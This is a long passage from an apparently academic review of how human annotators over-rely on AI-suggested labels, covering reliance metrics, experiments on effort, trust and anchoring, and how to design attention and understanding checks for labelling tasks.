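Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 crowdworkers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, which the researchers chose so that the AI was wrong on half. Among people who got the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. The researchers read the 72% as evidence that people could largely recognise wrong advice.

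A relative self-reliance of 72% means that people gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time. They gave up a wrong answer for right advice 30% of the time. Switching about equally often in both cases looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds than an ability to spot errors. Their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%. In a second group, where the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance was 39% and relative self-reliance was 69%, so people were somewhat better at switching when they should.

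Asking twice adds work and may also change the answers. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their own first answer, and note that many real workflows never ask for one. In most AI-assisted labelling, the suggestion is on the screen from the start. An annotator who has already chosen a label may keep it despite a wrong suggestion that they would have accepted if they had seen it first. Low overreliance in the two-step design is therefore weak evidence about a project that shows suggestions immediately. An unassisted control group is a better test for such projects.

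The ratios also leave out some possible harm. On five of the transit items, the annotator's first answer was wrong and the suggestion matched it. Without the suggestion, the annotator might have reconsidered some of these answers, but the agreement gave them no reason to.

### When no suggestion is simply wrong

All of these measures depend on knowing which suggestions are wrong. For a subjective question, such as whether a passenger's message sounds sarcastic, undercorrection, excess error and both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios are therefore undefined. What researchers can still measure is the shift from the unassisted baseline:

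shift = share of assisted annotators who give the suggested label − share of unassisted annotators who give it to the same item

If 30% of unassisted annotators call a message sarcastic and 55% do so after seeing "sarcastic" as a suggestion, the shift is 25 percentage points. The overlap ratio that Schroeder and colleagues used is a version of this comparison for crowds that can choose several labels. Comparing item by item is important because opposite shifts can cancel out in the total counts. If suggestions lead people to call 20 more messages sarcastic and 20 other messages not sarcastic, the total stays the same although 40 labels have changed.

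A shift shows that the suggestion influenced people, but not whether it replaced their judgement. Some annotators may have seen no sarcasm in the message and gone along with the model. Others may have read it too quickly, reread it because of the suggestion, and noticed a dry joke. The second group still gave their own reading, arguably a better one than they would have given alone, but both groups add to the 25 points.

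In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators looked for clues about speakers in short texts and missed several examples that the model correctly picked out. One was the Italian sentence "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!"), which counted as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian. An annotator who adds that label after seeing the model's answer has probably noticed the clue, since it is plain once pointed out.

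On subjective questions, asking the same person before and after they see the suggestion can show that their answer changed, but not whether they deferred to the model or noticed a joke they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues suggest analysing the errors on particular ambiguous labels. For example, a researcher could read the excerpts that gained a label and check whether each contains a passage that supports it. This would work better for a label like "mentions an employer" than for sarcasm, where the evidence is largely the reader's impression of the message.

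Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance in open-ended uses of AI by its outcomes, such as whether people achieved their goals. This is hard to apply to labelling, because the label is the outcome. But if a project set out to record people's unprompted readings, a large shift is a problem whichever explanation is right.

### Time, runs of acceptance and confidence

Time spent on each item, runs of accepted suggestions, and self-reported confidence are poor measures of overreliance, although they can help to find annotators who are not doing the task at all. A project may still be tempted to use them because it already has the data, while expert labels and control groups cost money.

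Very short times are informative, because nobody can read and judge a tweet in under a second. Ordinary differences in time are much harder to interpret. Worledge and colleagues' assisted students were both faster and more accurate, because quotations from the files meant they did not have to search. In Desmond and colleagues' experiment, workers took about 16 seconds when they opened the full list of labels and 8 seconds when they did not, so much of the difference may have come from searching a longer list. Long times do not rule out overreliance. Schroeder and colleagues' assisted annotators took longer than the control group and still adopted most of the suggestions.

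Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy in their emissions-table experiment. People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. When the researchers controlled for people's backgrounds and attitudes to AI, longer times were associated with accepting fewer wrong suggestions, but also with rejecting more right ones. Slower annotators may simply have been more suspicious of the AI.

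A good model should produce long runs of acceptance. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors fall at random, there is about a 60% chance that any ten suggestions in a row are all right, and a careful annotator would accept all ten. An annotator who copies nearly everything but occasionally changes a label would have shorter runs. When Beck and colleagues left out everyone who had given the same answer on all ten items, their main results did not change.

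Higher confidence is also ambiguous. In the New York experiment, it could have reflected either better understanding or mere reassurance. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording confidence as an additional measure because it may rise with reliance, but they caution that it may not match how often people are right. People's opinions of the suggestions may not match the suggestions' accuracy either. Desmond and colleagues' workers rated the two models about equally accurate, although one model's top label was right 44% of the time and the other's 59%. These two groups included only 35 workers, so a modest difference in ratings could have gone undetected.

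*Offloading Score* (2026) tested how strongly several signals correlated with the experimental condition that programmers worked under. The share of time they spent using AI had a correlation of only 0.17, and the mental effort they reported had almost none. A measure built from a step-by-step record of their work had a higher correlation of 0.37.

More detailed records of behaviour may therefore be worth collecting. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put false information into a chatbot's responses and measured how much it affected people's final answers. People who overrelied little tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had checked the response. Those who overrelied heavily kept going back to the response throughout the task. In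 labelling, a similar record might show whether an annotator scrolled through the whole text or opened the codebook before accepting a suggestion. But the researchers could interpret these habits only because they knew which information was false. Otherwise, people who kept going back to the response could just as well have been checking it.

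## Why do annotators accept suggestions they could have rejected?

Measures of overreliance show how often people accept wrong suggestions, but not why. What a project can do about overreliance depends on the reason. If annotators accept suggestions to save time, better pay or easier checking might help. If they don't know the rule they would need to spot the error, they need training. If they have good reason to think the model is more likely to be right, accepting its label may not be a mistake on their part.

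### Four explanations from survey research

Survey organisations faced this problem before language models existed. One person assigns a category code to each survey answer, and a second person checks the work with those codes in view. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that checkers in its experiments missed at least half of the coding errors. In a similar task, people who reviewed a list of housing units added only 81% of the homes missing from it. Checkers who can't see the earlier codes or list find more errors, but checking this way costs more and is harder to organise.

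Beck and colleagues applied four explanations from this research to AI suggestions. The simplest is that people accept a suggestion to save the mental effort of working through the item. They may also use rules of thumb, such as judging a model by its first few suggestions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think*, similarly propose that people rarely analyse each AI recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI.

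Annotators may also accept suggestions out of trust, because people who like a source or think it competent may give its answer more weight than the evidence in front of them. Finally, people expect a system's output to follow some logic. An annotator who sees "praise" suggested for a complaint about a late bus may assume there is a reason for the label and look for one.

These explanations overlap. Someone who trusts a model may adopt a rule of thumb of accepting its labels, which also saves effort. Beck and colleagues designed an experiment to test effort, first impressions and trust separately. They did not test the expectation of logic, because they could not observe what people assumed about the system.

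### An experiment with emissions tables

In the experiment, 2,784 crowdworkers in the US each checked ten greenhouse gas figures, attributed to an AI, against tables from company reports. Each figure was for a particular year and "scope". Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.

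The researchers had written all the suggestions themselves, which let them control where the errors fell. They copied the kinds of errors that language models had made in earlier work on the same material, for which experts had already established the right answers. They then varied three things at random, making eight groups:

- Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect, while the other half only had to mark it.
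- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 fee, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions, four wrong and three right, and the researchers scored only these.

To measure trust, the researchers asked 3,187 people six questions about AI and automation in a separate survey a week before the labelling task. Only 1,230 of them went on to do the task, so the researchers filled the other places with people whose attitudes they had not measured.

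### The effect of extra work

People who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections than people who only had to mark errors. They accepted more wrong suggestions, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Overall they were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), and the difference was statistically significant.

Beck and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for people's backgrounds, attitudes and the time they took. People who had to enter the figure still corrected and overcorrected less, but their accuracy was no different. The unadjusted comparison may be the better guide. The researchers assigned the extra work at random, so the groups were already comparable. The extra work also made people take longer, so controlling for time could hide part of its effect. The effect on accuracy was small in both analyses.

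The rise in undercorrection is less certain than the fall in overcorrection. Beck's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality*, gives regression results from an earlier version of the paper. Among people with no bonus whose first three suggestions were right, the extra work clearly reduced overcorrection, but its effect on undercorrection was not statistically significant.

People may have become reluctant to choose "incorrect" because it meant more work. Whether that reluctance does more harm than good depends on how often the model's suggestions are wrong. Alternatively, having to enter a figure may have made people search the table for it, and some may then have found that the suggestion was right. The longer times fit both explanations, since typing and searching each take time. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections,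 so that rejecting a suggestion takes no more work than accepting it.

### First impressions, pay and attitudes

The quality of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people treated the other seven. Beck and colleagues had expected it to, since earlier research had found that people rely more on a system if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Participants may have judged each table on its own, or they may have held views about AI that three examples could not change. Some may also have missed the early errors and so had no reason to think less of the AI.

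The bonus made no meaningful difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best, that the task was too hard for extra effort to help, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. It was small, averaging 7.5 pence per participant for ten tables, since one person in ten received £0.75.

People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. In the thesis, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) were about 38% higher for people in the more favourable half than for those in the less favourable half.

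Beck and colleagues describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The thesis's regression table only partly supports this, because some differences between ethnic groups were larger than those associated with attitudes. There was also a larger difference between the fastest quarter of participants and the rest, whose odds of accepting wrong suggestions were 42% to 48% lower.

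The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew about AI. They were also more accurate partly because the suggestions were unusually poor. Four of the seven were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted everything 43%. If a model is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could easily make a reviewer less accurate.

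### Carelessness or lack of knowledge?

The kinds of errors participants missed give some idea of whether they were not looking or did not know what to look for. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the suggested figure was misspelt, for example with two digits confused, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong cell of the table and belonged to a different year or scope. Anyone who compared the suggestion carefully with the table could have found both kinds of error. But participants caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the task's rules, such as the rule that a figure had to cover the whole company.

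About a fifth of participants missed the errors that needed only a careful look. If they were not checking properly, they would probably have missed the rule errors too. But 69% missed the rule errors, so about half of all participants seem to have checked and still not recognised the problem.

This is a rough estimate, since each kind of error appeared in only a few tables. It may also overstate how many people were unable to find the rule errors, because some who were willing to compare two numbers may not have been willing to reread the rules, which were at the bottom of every screen. Still, carelessness alone is unlikely to explain most of the missed rule errors.

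A table from BlackBerry is even clearer evidence of missing knowledge. The AI's suggestion was right, but people had to know the difference between two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions to see this. Only 21% judged it correctly. The rest rejected a right answer, which neither trust in the AI nor a wish to save effort would lead them to do.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not subtract the errors people would have made anyway. Many of the rule errors may be of this kind, since someone who does not know that a figure must cover the whole company could easily pick a partial figure without a suggestion.

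### When skipping the check makes sense

Even people who could find an error may reasonably decide not to look for it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a better answer, though not necessarily consciously. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

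(q − a) × B > C

Here q is the chance that the annotator's label is correct after checking, a is the chance that the suggestion is correct, B is what a correct label is worth to the annotator, and C is the time and effort that checking takes.

Suppose the transit agency's model is right on 95% of messages, and an annotator who checks each suggestion gets 98% right. If the agency pays ten cents for each right label, checking earns the annotator an average of 0.3 cents more per message. At 20 seconds per check, that is 54 cents an hour. An annotator on a flat fee earns nothing extra by checking unless the agency penalises poor work. Accepting suggestions unchecked can therefore make sense for the annotator, even though it leaves three extra errors in every hundred labels, which may matter a great deal to the agency.

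Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments, where a total of 731 crowdworkers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When workers saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small mazes, where checking was easier. Drawing the AI's proposed route on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in the others. Written directions, which were harder to follow than a drawn route, led people to accept more wrong suggestions.

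In one version, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the AI's mistakes obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. With so few participants, the true rate may not be zero, but people evidently do not follow suggestions they can see are wrong.

Higher pay also led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in a maze experiment, where each of the 114 participants earned one cent per right answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other. This seems to conflict with the emissions experiment, but the incentives were very different. The maze bonus rewarded every right answer, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants had to outperform 90% of the others to earn anything. Money also cannot help people apply a rule they do not understand, whereas solving a maze takes no special knowledge.

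A final experiment measured how much of a reward people would give up to make checking easier. Participants could earn a fixed reward for solving a maze with only a suggestion, or a smaller reward for solving it with a drawn route. They gave up more of the reward for the route in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a drawn route than for written directions. This supports the idea that people respond to how much effort checking takes.

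Labelling differs from these mazes in ways that could weaken the result. Some participants enjoyed the mazes, and every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether their account holds for tasks without a right answer. If the transit agency asks whether a message sounds sarcastic, an annotator who copies the suggestion is unlikely to be marked wrong. Annotators may therefore have even less reason to judge the message themselves.

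### Anchoring or sensible deference?

An annotator can also read the item carefully and still end up with the suggested label. Researchers often attribute this to anchoring. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the answer, so its influence was clearly an error.

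A suggestion from a reasonably good model gives some information about the correct answer. Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that following such advice may simply be a sensible use of information. He criticises an experiment in Rastogi and colleagues' *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), in which crowdworkers saw an AI's prediction while predicting whether students would pass or fail a class.

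Rastogi and colleagues told workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match. In the main task it was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its 36 predictions. The more time workers had for each student, from 10 to 25 seconds, the more often they disagreed with the reversed predictions. The researchers took this as evidence that more time reduces anchoring.

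Collins points out that the experiment recorded only whether people disagreed with the AI. Some workers may have started from its prediction and adjusted too little. Others may have trusted it unless they saw a clear reason not to. Both groups would have given the same answers.

Given what the researchers had told them, trusting the AI was reasonable. Suppose a worker thinks that a student has a 40% chance of failing, and the AI then predicts a fail. If the AI is right 85% of the time, whether students pass or fail, and its errors are unrelated to the worker's, Bayes' rule gives:

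odds of failing = (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 3.8

If the AI is 85% accurate, the chance of failing is about 79%, so the worker should switch to the AI's answer. At the AI's true accuracy of 58%, the chance would be about 48%, and the worker should keep their own answer by a narrow margin. Rastogi and colleagues model a rational person with Bayes' rule and treat bias as a departure from it. By that standard, workers were biased towards the AI only if they gave its predictions more weight than 85% accuracy would justify.

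The same objection applies to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts made estimates from tissue images on their own and with AI advice. They moved an average of 51% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* calls this a moderate anchoring effect, and found it whether or not the advice would have improved the estimate. But the experts could not know which advice would help, and a sensible person might also move halfway towards a second opinion they consider as good as their own. The effect was stronger under time pressure, which fits anchoring, but it is also reasonable to rely more on advice if you trust your own hurried estimates less.

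Collins adds that people usually follow good AI advice too little. This is a fair point if the goal is the most accurate answer and the model is better than the person. It is less relevant when the goal is an independent human reading, because a label the model suggested is still the model's, even if the annotator had good reasons to accept it.

Why annotators accept suggestions affects which remedy is likely to work. If they overestimate the model's accuracy, telling them its real accuracy should help. If the suggestion changes how they read the message they are labelling, knowing the model's accuracy may not be enough, and the project may need to collect their answer before showing them the suggestion.

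An experiment could separate anchoring from deference by varying how informative the suggestions are. One group of annotators would see suggestions from a model they know is 90% accurate, a second from a model they know is 60% accurate, and a third would see labels they know were drawn at random. A fourth would see no suggestions. Sensible deference should weaken as accuracy falls and disappear when the labels are random. If annotators shown a random label still choose it more often than the group without suggestions does, they are anchoring, as people did in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

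Researchers also need a standard for how much deference to the AI is sensible. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose recording each person's own answer before they see the AI's, then calculating the best result a rational person could expect from choosing between the two. They divide any shortfall from that result into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong items.

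The transit annotator who labelled messages twice disagreed with the model on 27 of them. The model was right on 17 of these and the annotator on 10. The annotator switched to the model's label 19 times and ended up with 17 right. Switching on the best 19 messages would have given 25 right labels, and switching only when the model was right would have given all 27. Of the annotator's ten wrong labels, two are reliance loss, from switching too often, and eight are discrimination loss, from switching on the wrong messages. In practice nobody can always know when to switch, so Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious benchmark.

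Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law school admission test and found that people had followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this had reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and simply making people more suspicious would not have fixed that. A high rate of following the AI does not prove anchoring, because people may be mistaken about its accuracy, as Rastogi and colleagues' workers were. An experiment therefore has to record what people believe about the AI, or control what they know.

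Another way to test for anchoring is to vary when people see the AI's suggestion. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment immediately, while others gave their own answer first and could then revise it. If an early suggestion anchors people, it should have had more influence on the group that saw it immediately, but Fogliato and colleagues found no clear differences in accuracy or error rates between the groups. This is some evidence against a large anchoring effect, but it is not conclusive, because if an AI is about as accurate as the people using it, they can follow it much more often without becoming noticeably more or less accurate.

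## How are attention and understanding checks built for a labelling task?

Some annotators accept a wrong suggestion because they have not read the item, and others because they do not know the rule or cannot apply it. Attention checks can test for the first problem and understanding checks for the second. The most informative checks are ordinary labelling items with known answers. In AI-assisted labelling, though, a right answer to such an item is weak evidence of attention or understanding if the AI had already suggested the right label.

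### Is the annotator reading?

The simplest check is an instructed answer, which tells people what to choose. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that asks people to select "Slightly disagree", supposedly to confirm that their computer is working properly with the researchers' system. In the transit agency's task, a message could read "Please label this one 'other'", and anyone who read it could pass without having opened the codebook.

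Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced a harder test of reading. People see a question about sports and a list of sports to click, but a block of instructions tells them to ignore the list and click the question's title. Anyone who skims the instructions and picks a sport fails. In a paper version of the test, 29% of students with little interest in the study failed, compared with 14% of similar students who were supervised.

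To find out whether people who failed the check had also skimmed the rest of a study, the researchers asked 213 students what they would pay for a soda on a hot beach. Two versions of the question differed by only a few words, which said the soda came from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. Students who passed the check offered an average of $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Offers from the 46% who failed did not differ significantly between the two versions.

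Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues found less support for this kind of check in a much larger analysis, covering 66 rounds of data collection in which 194,433 people took part in an experiment and then answered a check. About 40% failed. Those who failed still responded to the experimental treatments, though less strongly, and excluding them left the main conclusions unchanged. Treatment effects were no stronger among people who passed a trap question like Oppenheimer's than among people who failed one. The difference in treatment effects between those who passed and those who failed was largest when the check asked about what people had just read in the study. Labelling projects therefore have some reason to prefer checks that use the task's own material.

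### Does the annotator know the rules and apply them?

One way to build a check is to ask annotators about the guidelines. The transit agency could ask, "Which label does a message get if it reports a delay and also thanks the driver?" The question tests whether annotators remember the rule or can at least find it.

Such quizzes can remove many people. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, discuss a survey of 529 crowdworkers in which a quiz on the consent form removed 136 people and attention checks removed only 16. These numbers may exaggerate the difference between the two methods, because if the quiz came first, it had probably already removed many careless participants.

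An annotator can know a rule and still fail to apply it. For example, they may remember that any reported fault makes a message a complaint, yet not notice that "finally came, forty minutes late" reports a fault. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, the rules were on every screen, and most people still missed the errors that depended on them.

A gold item tests whether annotators can apply the rules. The people who wrote the transit codebook could label the late-bus message themselves, agree that it is a complaint, and mix it in with the other messages. To label it correctly, an annotator has to read the message, know the rule and see that it applies. A wrong answer doesn't show which of these steps failed, so a project may also need a guideline question. An annotator who answers that question correctly but mislabels the late-bus message probably needs practice with examples rather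 than another look at the codebook.

Gold items depend on experts, who are expensive and have no special authority on some questions. An expert in public transport, for example, is no better than anyone else at judging whether a message sounds sarcastic. For such questions, a project can instead use items that nearly all earlier annotators labelled the same way.

Psychologists have used the same solution. *Replicability of representational similarity and its role in successful memory retrieval*, a 2026 brain-imaging study, asked people largely subjective questions about objects, but included a few objects for which most people would give the same answer, such as a campfire for a question about being stranded, where the answer was clearly "yes". In an earlier experiment without brain scans, similar items had identified people who were not fully following the instructions, including some whose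 memory scores were good enough to stay in the study. Excluding those people made the effect being studied substantially larger.

### How Schroeder and colleagues built their checks

The understanding checks in the community conversations experiment were consensus items of this kind. Schroeder and colleagues built them in four steps:

1. In a pilot, 15 crowdworkers labelled 19 excerpts from the New York conversations, and 20 crowdworkers labelled 20 excerpts from the Boston ones.
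2. The researchers ranked pairs of excerpts and labels by how many annotators agreed on them. Agreement was low to medium overall, as they expected for a subjective task.
3. They chose four New York pairs on which 13 or 14 of the 15 annotators had agreed. For the Boston pairs they chose, 15 to 18 of the 20 had agreed.
4. In the main experiment, each annotator received two check items, which the researchers drew at random from the set for that city and placed at random among about 20 ordinary excerpts.

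In one New York check item, a grandparent describes urging their adult children to get the grandchildren vaccinated, because Covid was new and nobody knew how it would affect them. The expected label was "family and friends". In another, a speaker says that a $100 payment for getting vaccinated came at a good time, shortly before their daughter started school. The expected label was the one for incentives.

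These items test whether annotators can apply the codebook to a clear case, not whether they remember it, because Schroeder and colleagues linked the codebook at the top of the task and let annotators bring up a label's definition on screen. Annotators also had to spend at least three minutes reading the codebook before starting.

The grandparent item may not require much understanding of the codebook. It mentions sons, a daughter and grandchildren, so an annotator who only matched words to labels would probably pass. But a very careful annotator who read the codebook strictly might fail. The label belongs to a group called "external motivations", which covers outside influences on people's health decisions, and here the speaker is influencing the family instead of the other way round.

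If 13 or 14 of 15 people in the pilot chose the expected label, 7% to 13% did not, and presumably some of them were paying attention. The true share of people who would choose a different label is probably a little higher, because the researchers picked the pairs with the most agreement and some of that agreement will have been luck. The failure rate in the main experiment, 11.6%, was within the pilot's range.

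A pilot also protects annotators from mistakes in the guidelines. The New York codebook, as it appears in the paper's appendix, uses a church helping someone find childcare as an example of both "civic organizations" and fear of the virus. If a project turned that example into a test item for fear of the virus, sensible annotators would fail it. Low agreement in a pilot would expose the problem.

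### Should a check item come with a suggestion?

In AI-assisted labelling, a project also has to decide whether to show a suggestion with a check item, and whether that suggestion should be right. This choice determines what the result means:

| Suggestion on the check item | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The annotator judged the item or copied the suggestion | The annotator misread the item or the rule, answered carelessly, or distrusted the AI |
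| Wrong | The annotator caught this error | The annotator followed the suggestion, or would have got the item wrong anyway |
| None | The annotator can label an easy item alone | The annotator misread the item or the rule, answered carelessly, or had another defensible reading |

Checks on easy items expose an annotator who copies AI suggestions only when the suggestion shown is wrong. Suppose two annotators would each get 95% of easy items right on their own, but one judges every item independently and the other copies any suggestion on the screen. The independent annotator passes about 95% of the checks whether the suggestion is right, wrong or absent. The copier passes 95% of the checks with no suggestion, all of those with a right suggestion, and none of those with a wrong one.

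Checks without suggestions are still useful for comparison. If an annotator passes them but fails equally easy items that come with a wrong suggestion, the suggestion is the likely cause.

Schroeder and colleagues do not report whether the check items included suggested labels in the assisted groups. They told those groups to expect a list of suggestions after each excerpt, so a check item without one might have stood out. If the check items did have lists, the lists probably included the expected label, since a model is likely to get such clear cases right, and an annotator could have passed by copying it.

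A project can also combine a suggestion with an instructed answer. If the message says "Please label this one 'other'" and the suggestion below it is "praise", anyone who chooses "praise" has probably copied the suggestion without reading the message. But an annotator who reads every message and still defers to the model on difficult ones would pass this check.

### How many checks, and where?

Passing one check is only a rough guide to whether someone will pass another. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) looked for contradictions in a large American political survey after the polling firm had removed people who rushed or gave too many identical answers in a row. About 5% of the remaining respondents in 2020, and 6% in 2022, supported both allowing abortion as a matter of choice and banning it in all circumstances. Just as many wanted both more and fewer police. Only about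 2% contradicted themselves on both topics.

Fewer than half of the people who contradicted themselves on one topic did so on the other. The two kinds of contradiction are still related, since chance alone would have produced both in only about 0.3% of people. Blatte and Schaffner consider two explanations, both of which fit their data. People's attention may come and go during a survey, or it may be fairly stable but hard to measure with a single question. They also cite a 2020 study by Kennedy and colleagues in which 84% of "bogus" respondents, such as people who approved of everything, passed traditional attention checks.

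More checks give a better measurement. *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys* (Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues, 2019) found that four checks were enough to identify inattentive people, using item-response theory, which estimates a person's underlying attention from the pattern of passes and failures. Four checks would add a fifth to the work of someone labelling 20 items. Two checks per person, as in the New York experiment, are too few to judge an individual, but across hundreds of annotators they can show whether one group fails more often than another.

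Evidence on where to put the checks is mixed. *Attention check placement and formatting*, which reports an experiment by the polling firm YouGov, found that people were more likely to pass a check placed late in a survey than one placed early. But *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates*, a 2026 preprint with 15,159 participants in five surveys, found that an item's position in a survey made little difference.

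Labelling is more repetitive than most surveys, and Schroeder and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 35 minutes on it. With AI suggestions, an annotator could begin by judging each item and gradually come to accept whatever the model suggests. A check only at the start would miss that change, so it seems safer to spread checks through the task. A question about the codebook before the first item can catch people who have not understood it.

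### How difficult and how visible should they be?

A check that is too hard measures comprehension or patience as much as attention. *Do instructional manipulation checks measure inattention or miscomprehension* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which all 21 participants passed a short instructional manipulation check, but six failed a long one. Some of the six had rushed. Others had spent more time and effort on the long check than other participants did, so they had probably misunderstood it. The experiment shows that people can fail a check after reading it carefully, though 21 participants are too few to establish how common this is.

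Labelling items are hard to pass by luck. Someone who clicks at random has a one in two chance of passing a yes-or-no check, but only a one in four chance of passing an item with the transit agency's four labels, and about a 6% chance of passing two such items in a row. A project can therefore keep the items easy for careful annotators without letting many random clickers through.

Easy items are less useful for detecting overreliance, because an annotator may reject an absurd suggestion on an easy item and still follow plausible ones on hard items. But using hard items as checks will fail more people who have thought about the item and reached a different answer. This trade-off is especially awkward for consensus items, which projects choose because there is little to disagree about.

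Checks also need to be inconspicuous. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016) report in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* that more than 90% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk routinely pass instructional manipulation checks. They attribute this to the platform's incentives, because workers need good ratings to get future jobs. Because of those incentives, workers might also learn to recognise checks and save their effort for them.

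Researchers try to make attention checks hard to spot. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a study of how people judge political sources, one check began like the ordinary questions around it, then asked for an answer of 73. Another three checks, grouped in a block, used the same layout as the real questions.

Understanding checks are harder to spot because they are real excerpts from the same material. In AI-assisted labelling, however, annotators may recognise the checks and take more care if every ordinary item has a suggestion and the checks have none. A project that wants to use checks without suggestions could also leave suggestions off some ordinary items, which would give it a small sample of unassisted labels.

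### Why attentive people fail, and whom to exclude

People can understand an attention check and still refuse to follow it. *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* (Silber, Roßmann and Gummer, 2022) reports two web surveys in which 61% of the people who failed an instructed-answer check seemed to have done so deliberately. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying. More people passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check.

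Some people fail a check because they take the question more literally than its author did. In one well-known check, the expected answer is to disagree with the statement "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns." Curran and Hauser (2019) had people think aloud as they answered questions of this type. Participants occasionally gave valid reasons for answers that researchers would have counted as careless, much more often on some questions than on others. A labelling project could test its check items in a pilot by asking annotators who missed the expected label to explain their choice.

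Annotators are probably less likely to deliberately refuse an understanding check, since it looks like any other item to label. They may be more likely to read it literally, as with the grandparent who urged the family to vaccinate.

A project team then has to decide how many failed checks to allow. Participants in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* had to pass four attention checks and two memory checks to stay in the data. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* was more lenient and required participants to pass only two of three checks.

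Suppose a careful person passes each check 95% of the time, a careless person passes half the time, and the results are independent. Requiring six passes out of six would exclude 98% of careless people, but also 26% of careful ones. Requiring two out of three would exclude fewer than 1% of careful people, but only half of the careless ones. Schroeder and colleagues' items were harder to pass than the checks in this example. If careful annotators passed each item 90% of the time, excluding anyone who failed even one would remove 19% of them.

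Exclusion can also change whose judgements enter the dataset. Blatte and Schaffner cite earlier findings that young, Black, male and less educated respondents were more likely to fail attention checks. If the transit agency wants to know which messages passengers find sarcastic, removing more people from some groups than from others could change the answer. In a subjective task, excluding people who disagree with a consensus item also risks removing those who read the material differently from the majority.

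An alternative is to help people pass the check. In a second experiment, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the check at the start and made 144 students repeat it until they got it right. Fifty failed on the first attempt, and 35 of those passed on the second. The 50 then answered the soda question much as the other students did, offering $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's. Most of them evidently could read carefully once they had to. A labelling project could explain the rule to annotators who fail a practice item and let them try again. A warning alone may not work. When Blatte and Schaffner told respondents that their answers were contradictory, the respondents were no more attentive in the rest of the survey.

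### Do checks change how people answer afterwards?

A check can make people more careful, which is good for the labels but makes it harder to measure how carefully annotators normally work. In *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks* (2015), Hauser and Schwarz gave people an instructional manipulation check either before or after a set of maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people have to say how long 100 machines would need to make 100 widgets. Many answer 100 minutes, but the right answer is five. People who took the check first did better on the puzzles, and the same happened in a second experiment with questions about probability. The check may have taught them to look out for tricks.

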